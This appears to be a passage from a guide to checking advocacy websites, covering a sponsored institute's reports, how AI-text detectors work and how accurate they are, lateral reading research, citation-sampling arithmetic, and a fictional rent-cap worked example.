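Unlike Acutus, Hanover discloses its sponsor. According to a notice at the foot of its pages, Piro, an American marketing firm, distributes the material on behalf of Havas Media Germany, which was acting for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. The Jerusalem Post reports that Piro's number in the US foreign-agent register is 7732. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, report what they receive and file copies of what they distribute.

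Anyone can read those filings. They include a $900,000 invoice for developing the project, a $100,000 invoice for two months' work, and the reports themselves. Hanover Institute's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), for example, carries the registration unit's stamp from 7 August, the day after the institute updated the report. The registrant is the company Piro, so a reader looking up the institute should search for Piro as well.

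Hanover names no researchers. On its website, it argues that a finding "should stand or fall on its sources" and that the subject attracts harassment. People who write about this conflict do get threats, but the first argument would be more persuasive if the sources were easy to check. 404 Media found that the articles cite real sources but do not link to them, so a reader has to search for each one by title. Hanover publishes 30 reports a day, too many for an outsider to check this way.

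Finding every source would not show that an article's argument is sound, either. One article on whether Israel had a policy of starving Gaza argued that several organisations reaching the same conclusion should not count as several pieces of evidence, because all of them had gathered material and applied their own standards to it. The organisations may all be real and the count correct, but to judge the article, a reader would have to open their reports and see whether they relied on the same observations or made separate ones.

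Hanover also seems to be writing for chatbots. Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", meant to influence what chatbots tell their users, and Hanover's site has an `llms.txt` file, which summarises a website for AI programs. Acutus had one too. Ordinary companies and software projects also publish these files, so the file alone is weak evidence of anything. The larger risk here is that a reader will see Hanover's claims in a chatbot's answer, without the notice at the foot of the page.

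### How AI-text detectors work

Early detectors measured how predictable a text was. Because an LLM builds text from words it rates as likely, another LLM will usually find the result easy to predict, while people make odder choices. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words, and pᵢ is the probability the measuring model assigned to the i-th word based on the words before it. If the model assigned every word a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Low perplexity suggests machine writing.

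Detectors can mistake human writing for AI text when it is predictable. Famous passages that appear many times in the training text have very low perplexity, and so does plain prose with a small vocabulary. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them, but they classified essays by American schoolchildren almost perfectly. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the non-native essays, the false-positive rate fell to about 12%. Detectors could wrongly flag a campaign site run by immigrants or translated from another language for the same reason.

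Newer commercial detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. Pangram's developers pair each human text with an AI-written one on the same subject and of similar length, so that the classifier has to learn differences in writing rather than topic. They then find human texts that it still flags by mistake and retrain it with those included. The classifier gives each text a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which the tool reports AI. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human text.

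### Tests of detectors and of readers

The best commercial detectors are much better than they were in 2023. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and a free detector on passages of many kinds and lengths. The commercial tools did better than the free one. Pangram's rates of false positives and missed AI text were both close to zero, including on passages of 50 words or less and on text run through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites AI text to escape detection. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy.

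Some people can identify AI text as well as detectors can. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...*, paid annotators to judge 300 non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five people who often used LLMs for writing was wrong on only one article, which beat most of the detectors tested, even when the AI text had been paraphrased or humanized. Annotators who seldom used LLMs did little better than guessing. If a page sounds human to someone who has never used a chatbot, that is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it.

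Text that a person and a model wrote together is harder for detectors to classify. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had models polish human writing to varying degrees and ran a dozen detectors on about 15,000 samples. The detectors often flagged texts with only minimal polishing, and had trouble telling slight AI involvement from heavy involvement. A page that a campaigner wrote and a chatbot corrected for grammar might get the same label as a page written entirely by a chatbot. Pangram's label for 28% of the Acutus articles, "partially AI-generated", is also hard to interpret without the site's code.

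These tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Detector companies have to retrain their tools as new models appear, and good scores on older models do not guarantee good scores on newer ones. Acutus is a useful check from 2026 because the evidence from its code does not depend on the prose and is consistent with Pangram's results. The Hanover articles don't provide such a check because the institute has not published its drafts or said how it writes the articles.

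### Prose habits

Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing lists habits that readers can look for without software. Models tend to exaggerate the importance of ordinary subjects, for example by calling a bus station a testament to a town's spirit. They end sentences with empty clauses that begin with "highlighting" or "underscoring", list things in threes, and deny one idea to introduce another, as in "not just a park but a symbol of renewal". They also attribute opinions to unnamed experts.

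People have all of these habits too, and press officers had them long before chatbots. Advocacy writing is meant to make its subject sound important, so exaggerating that importance is particularly poor evidence of AI writing on a campaign page. Claims credited to unnamed experts are worth checking whoever wrote them, because the reader can ask for the names.

Such signs also go out of date. The most famous was "delve", which ChatGPT used far more often than people did. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, found that the word became much rarer in arXiv abstracts soon after people began pointing it out in early 2024, while "significant", which ChatGPT also overuses, kept spreading. Writers had evidently learned to delete the well-known sign but not the less obvious one. AI companies also change their models' style between versions, and anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid the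 habits on a published list. People who read a lot of AI text may also pick up its phrases.

Old signs of AI writing can still help date a page. A text from this year that uses the AI vocabulary of 2023 may come from an old or cheap model, the kind most likely to invent links. The Hanover articles are written differently. 404 Media quotes the sentence "The reframe is the denominator", which contains no word on any 2023 list of AI vocabulary but is strange enough to make a reader look again.

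Odd wording can suggest that a text was translated. An article on the Burke Institute's site called Germany's former "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so OpenAI concluded that the writer had probably drafted the article in one of them and run it through a translation program. This was more useful for finding out who ran the site than knowing whether a model wrote the article.

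### What a flag is worth

As with reference checkers, a detector's flag is worth less when few of the pages tested are AI-written.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 campaign pages are AI-written and that a detector catches 90% of them, or 180. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 8 of the 800 human pages, so 180 of its 188 flags are right, or 96%. If the rate is 10%, it flags 80 human pages, and only 180 of its 260 flags are right, or 69%. In general,

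chance that a flag is right = s × c / (s × c + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the share of pages that are AI-written, c is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate. The table keeps c at 90%.

| Share of pages that are AI-written | Flag is right if f is 1% | Flag is right if f is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 32% |
| 20% | 96% | 69% |
| 50% | 99% | 90% |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true share for advocacy sites. The reader can adjust the assumed share for a particular site using evidence from outside the text. An established charity with named staff might belong in the top row, where a flag from a poor detector is more likely wrong than right. A site with invented reporters and a month-old domain belongs in the bottom row or beyond it.

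An unflagged page may still be AI-written. If 20% of pages are AI-written and a detector catches 90% of them, with a 1% false-positive rate, about 2.5% of unflagged pages are AI-written. If heavy editing cuts the share it catches to 50%, that rises to about 11%.

The Acutus and Hanover investigations tested several articles, which is better than testing one. A detector with a 10% false-positive rate should flag about nine of 94 human-written articles, and Pangram flagged 91 at Acutus as wholly or partly AI-written. But articles on the same site are not independent tests. If one person wrote them all in an unusually plain style, a detector could make the same mistake on every one.

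A reader can check for false positives by running the detector on something the same organisation published before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, if the Wayback Machine has a copy. If the tool flags the old pages too, its result for the new ones means little. Removing quotations and bibliographies before testing also helps, because other people's words can push the score either way.

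## Which checks to run first, and what to do with the result

Checking every source on a long advocacy page can take hours, plus days of waiting for email replies. Most readers have about five minutes, so they should start with quick checks that can still give a clear answer.

### A reader with five minutes

1. **Find out who is behind the site (two minutes).** The reader leaves the page and searches for the site's name in quotation marks. Adding `-site:` and the site's address removes its own pages from the results.
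2. **Pick the claim that carries the argument (half a minute).** Without this claim the page would have no case. It is often a figure, and often in the headline or the opening paragraph.
3. **Check that claim against the primary record (two minutes).** The reader opens the table, journal or court record that would hold it.
4. **Look for a better source (the time left).** Someone who wants to know whether rent caps slow down building needs evidence about rent caps, not a verdict on one page.

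The main claim's sources are worth checking first because false sources tend to appear where real ones are lacking, as in the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's filing. A page can have 19 sound sources for background facts and a false one for its conclusion.

Teachers use a similar sequence called SIFT, which *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) lists as four steps: Stop, Investigate the source, Find better coverage, and Trace claims to their original context. Tracing comes earlier in the list here because finding that a source doesn't exist can settle the question at once. The same paper recommends "click restraint", or looking through the search results before opening one.

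### The evidence for lateral reading

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what others say about it. Wineburg and McGrew (2017) introduced the term in *Lateral Reading*, for which they watched 10 professional fact checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students judge live websites. One was minimumwage.com, which published claims that higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. The site listed the Employment Policies Institute, a supposedly nonpartisan research body, as its parent. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both.

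All ten fact checkers traced the site to Berman, in an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds. Six of the historians did so in an average of six minutes, and 40% of the students in an average of seven. The fact checkers left the opening page after about half a minute. After five minutes, 80% of the students still had not looked into who was behind the site, and the researchers prompted them to do so.

In another task, seven of the ten historians pointed to the references under an article by a small, strongly anti-gay group of paediatricians as a reason to trust it. Most of the references were to real journals, but invented ones would probably have been just as reassuring.

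This was a small study of people who already had the skill, so it doesn't show that others can learn it. Controlled studies have tested that. In one, high-school teachers in Lincoln, Nebraska, gave six one-hour lessons in lateral reading over three months. The study compared 271 taught students with 228 in ordinary classes, according to the abstract reprinted on beSpacific. Digital Inquiry Group's *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* reports that the taught students improved significantly at judging credibility. Wineburg, whose team ran the study, wrote in Education Week (2023) that these students "nearly doubled" their ability to make wise choices.

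Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled studies of ways to teach people to judge sources. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between the taught and untaught groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. Lateral reading had the largest effect of the four approaches compared, with a g of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.75) across 14 studies. With an effect of that size, the average taught person would outscore about 71% of untaught people. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a very large positive one.

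More recent trials of short lessons are less encouraging:

- **Germany, 2026.** *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* tested a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults. Instruction in lateral reading or in searching for a claim produced small gains, not all of them statistically distinguishable from zero. Two weeks later, the instructed groups were no longer distinguishable from the control group, which had also improved.
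- **Sweden, 2025.** Nygren and Efimova (2025), in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*, found no significant effect of a fact-checking workshop after three months. They had planned for 1,000 students and ended up with 459, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

These trials mostly measure whether people keep up a habit after one lesson, so they are weak evidence against the method for someone who has the steps in front of them.

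Outside sources also seem to be a better guide than the look of the page. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions* reports a preregistered experiment with 1,336 people. Those who learned to consult outside sources believed true news more and false news less, while those who learned to look for cues such as odd formatting became more sceptical of both. Someone who relies on signs of AI writing risks doubting genuine sites as well as fake ones.

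Searching online about false news stories can also make people more likely to believe them, as Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality pages. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* puts the increase at 19%, in a group of 3,006 people. Searching for an advocacy page's own wording carries a similar risk because it is likely to return copies of the page.

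Lateral reading also works only if somebody has written about the site. One fact checker recognised minimumwage.com's parent organisation through SourceWatch, a website that tracks front groups, and a *New York Times* reporter's account of visiting the organisation's office. A month-old site may have no such coverage, and the reader then has to rely on checking the main claim.

### A writer or editor who must rely on the page

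An editor who wants to repeat a page's claims needs more than a reason to distrust the page. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Order | Check | Time | What a bad result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who runs the site | 2–10 minutes | A motive, but not that any claim is false |
| 2 | The main claim in its primary record | 2–15 minutes | That the claim is wrong, if the record contradicts it |
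| 3 | Exact titles of studies, citations of cases | 1–2 minutes each | Strong for journal articles and published US rulings, weak for small reports |
| 4 | The passage behind each working link | 1–5 minutes each | That the source does not support the claim |
| 5 | Dead links in the Wayback Machine | 1 minute each | Little for one link, more for several on different sites |
| 6 | Op-eds and quotations | 5–30 minutes each | Strong for an op-ed in a searchable paper, weak for most quotations |
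| 7 | Emails to authors, clerks and press offices | Days of waiting | Often enough to settle the question |
| 8 | An AI-text detector | 1 minute | Nothing about whether the sources are real |

The detector is quick, but it comes last because the editor has to check the sources whether a person or an AI wrote the page. It makes sense to send the emails as soon as a title search fails and continue the other checks while waiting for replies.

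Looking up exact titles comes early because it catches the most common kind of fake citation. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch cite an analysis of 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 66 were completely invented and 27 had some false details. Only four used another work's identifier, such as its DOI.

### How many sources to check

If a share p of a page's sources is fake and a reader checks n of them at random, then

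chance of finding at least one fake = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

because each check has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a genuine source, and all n have to do so for the reader to find nothing.

| Share that is fake | 5 checks | 10 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | 11 |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 22 |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 45 |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 114 |

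The formula treats the list of sources as very long. On a short list the odds of finding a fake are a little better, since the reader never checks the same source twice. If a list has 20 sources and one is fake, ten checks will find it half the time, compared with the 40% the formula gives.

Ten checks are therefore enough to catch a page whose bibliography a chatbot wrote from memory, but not to rule out fabricated sources. Even if a quarter of a page's sources were fake, ten random checks would miss all of them about 6% of the time.

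Random checks are most likely to miss invalid citations in careful documents, which contain few of them. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) searched 2.2 million citations in 56,381 computer-science papers and found 604 papers with at least one invalid citation. About 89% of the affected papers had only one. The papers searched averaged 39 citations, so checking ten at random would find a single invalid one about a quarter of the time.

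Checking the most suspicious sources works better than checking a random sample if the signs of suspicion are more common among fakes. Suppose 5% of all sources are fake, but 20% of the suspicious ones are. Checking ten suspicious sources then gives an 89% chance of finding at least one fake, compared with 40% for ten random ones. A recent date is one useful sign. When Xu and colleagues had 13 models list computer-science papers, 28% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated 2025. The models' training data ended around then, and a model that searches the web would probably not show such a steep rise. Sources on obscure subjects are also suspicious, as are sources whose findings are exactly what the campaign needs.

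A random sample is better for catching unsupported citations, which usually look no different from good ones, and for estimating the share of bad citations on the whole page. If four of ten suspicious sources are fake, the rest of the page could still be sound. After checking the main claim, a fair compromise is to check five suspicious sources and five random ones, which in the same example would find a fake about 75% of the time.

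One fake is a reason to check all the rest, because a chatbot that invented one reference may have supplied the whole list.

### A full worked example

Everything in the Port Ellery example is fictional except the *Pennell* ruling. "Five Reasons to Scrap the Rent Caps" is a page on the website of a campaign called Homes for Port Ellery. It cites 20 sources and argues that the caps have made housing more expensive and scarcer.

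A reader with five minutes searches for the campaign's name, excluding its own pages, and finds a report in the *Port Ellery Courier* that a landlords' association funds it. The funding gives the campaign a motive but doesn't show that it is wrong about rents. The reader then checks its main claim, that rents rose 41% in four years "according to the housing department", and finds that the figure in the department's table is 14%. The reader can stop checking and use the department's figure.

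An editor who is writing about the campaign carries on through all 20 sources.

| Source | What the editor finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Housing department, rents up 41% | The table gives 14% for the same years | False figure from a real source |
| Harlan and Voss, study of rent caps | The journal issue has no such pages, and Harlan says there is no such paper | Does not exist |
| Op-ed by former mayor Alma Reddick | The *Courier* did not run it, and Reddick denies writing it | Does not exist |
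| *Delmar Tenants' Union v. Town of Port Ellery* | The docket number belongs to a boundary dispute, and the clerk's index has neither party | Does not exist |
| *Pennell v. City of San Jose*, "against rent control" | A real Supreme Court case, which the landlords lost | Unsupported |
| Housing director Paul Renner on lost building permits | The council's video shows that Renner went on to say they came back | Cut short |
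| "2022 Rental Market Review" | Dead link, no archived copy, and no reply from the town | Undecided |
| 13 others | Twelve support the page, and one dead link has an archived copy that does too | Sound |

Seven of the 20 sources have problems, so checking five at random would have found a bad one 92% of the time. Most of the sound sources support uncontroversial facts, such as the town's population and the date the caps began.

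The editor asks the campaign for copies of the missing sources. The campaign withdraws the court case and offers the 2018 article by Harlan and Ortiz in place of the missing study, but that article reports no effect on building.

### Chatbots as checkers

Chatbots can do some of this work, but published tests give little reason to trust their answers. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 100 references, half of them invalid, and asked whether each was valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. Baidu's ERNIE scored highest, at 56%, but it called nearly every reference invalid, including 44 of the 50 valid ones.

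A result that far below chance is odd. The references came from published papers, so the invalid ones had already got past reviewers and were probably hard to spot. The researchers turned on web search through a third-party service, which may not have activated each company's full tools. All the models were released in 2025 or earlier. GPT-5.2, which Shi and colleagues tested, often flagged genuine references as false. Today's best models are much more capable and would probably do far better with proper access to the databases.

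Even a better model can confirm a fake source if other websites cite it. An exact search for the Reddick op-ed returns two other campaign sites that cite it, and a chatbot that searches the web may read both and report that the op-ed exists. Citation counts can also make a wrong title for a real paper look correct. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that gave the same wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix, and Google Scholar showed 220 citations of that version. They traced the mistake to a probable source, the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers.

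Two models may also agree because they learned from similar text. Advocacy pages that mix good and bad sources may be particularly hard for models to judge. In pilot tests for *The Synthetic Web* (2026), models had trouble telling medium-credibility websites from low- or high-credibility ones.

As with official figures, a chatbot is safest for finding the primary record. To check a claim against a long report, the reader can give the chatbot the report's text, ask for the exact sentence that supports the claim, and search the report for it. If the sentence isn't there, the chatbot has made it up or paraphrased it.

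### How often people check

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch describe a contradiction in a survey, in which 87% of researchers said they always verified AI citations but 42% pasted references without checking. In the *GhostCite* paper, which reported the survey, the two figures come from different questions put to different groups.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Would you still verify a perfect-looking reference from an AI tool? | Always: 65 of 75 AI users (86.7%) |
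| Have you ever pasted a BibTeX entry from the internet without checking it? | Yes: 39 of 94 respondents (41.5%), of whom 13 said "often" |

Most respondents used Google Scholar to get their BibTeX entries, which are ready-made references that reference software can read. Someone could check every AI reference and still have pasted in an unchecked BibTeX entry years ago, so the answers don't contradict each other. But Xu and colleagues suspect that people exaggerated their diligence, which is plausible. The survey was also small, and its respondents were mostly students and computer scientists.

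Of the 30 respondents who had reviewed papers for conferences, 23 did not check the references carefully. This was a problem before chatbots, too. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a 2003 study of how misprints spread, which estimated that authors had copied 70–90% of citations from other papers' lists without reading the original. So an editor can't assume that a source is sound just because several careful people have cited it.

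### Before publishing AI-assisted text

A writer who has used a chatbot should check every source, because the sampling formula shows how easily a sample can miss a single fake. Xu and colleagues advise looking up each title in a trusted index and reading at least the abstract. That is enough to show that a paper exists and is on the right subject, but checking a particular figure or finding requires reading the passage it comes from.

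- **Start from the sources.** Asking a chatbot to add citations to finished text invites invention, as Naboulsi's experiment showed. It is safer to collect and read the sources first.
- **Keep a record.** For each claim, the writer notes the address, the date, and the sentence that supports it. If there is no sentence to paste, the claim has to change or go.
- **Copy quotations from the original.** A quotation that has passed through a chatbot may be a paraphrase or an invention, as in the Ars Technica case.
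- **Check again after the last edit.** A chatbot asked only to polish the prose can still alter a number or a name, so the writer should compare both with the record before publishing.

### Reporting a fake

The first step is to save a dated copy of the site before contacting anyone, since owners often change or delete pages once someone asks about them. The Wayback Machine's "Save Page Now" form makes a copy that other people can open, which is better evidence than an easily altered screenshot. Some sites block the archive, so a screenshot showing the address and date is also worth taking. The investigator should also save the page each disputed link leads to, even if it is only an error message.

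The next step is to ask the publisher a neutral question, such as "Could you send me a copy of the 2022 review, or the address where you found it?", and allow a few days for a reply. Automatic checks are often wrong. Xu and colleagues' software flagged 2,530 citations it could not match. Sixteen assistants reviewed them over about a month and confirmed only 739 as invalid. Another 1,301 were genuine, and the rest pointed to websites and other non-academic sources. Some of the untraceable citations may also be real papers that the public can't access.

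A published finding should state what the finder searched, when, and what turned up. It should not guess at how the fake got there.

| Finding | Fair wording | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| The study's pages are not in the journal, and the named author denies it | "The journal did not publish this article, and Harlan says there is no such paper." | "The campaign invented a study." |
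| The review can't be found | "The link returns an error. On 3 March we found no copy in the Wayback Machine or on the town's website, and the town has not replied." | "The review is fake." |
| The figure is wrong | "The housing department's table gives 14%, not 41%." | "The campaign lied about rents." |

The wording in the last column may be true, but it needs evidence about the people involved, such as an internal email or an admission. Without that evidence, an accusation can be unfair to someone who trusted a chatbot, and may prompt a legal threat that distracts from the finding.

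It also helps to link to the saved copy instead of the live page, since links from respectable sites made The Editorial's story look better supported. The person or organisation that the fake misrepresents should be told too, because a publisher may take their complaint more seriously. But when Xu and colleagues asked researchers what they do about a suspicious or clearly fake reference in a published paper, 44% of the answers were to ignore it or to check it privately and take no action.
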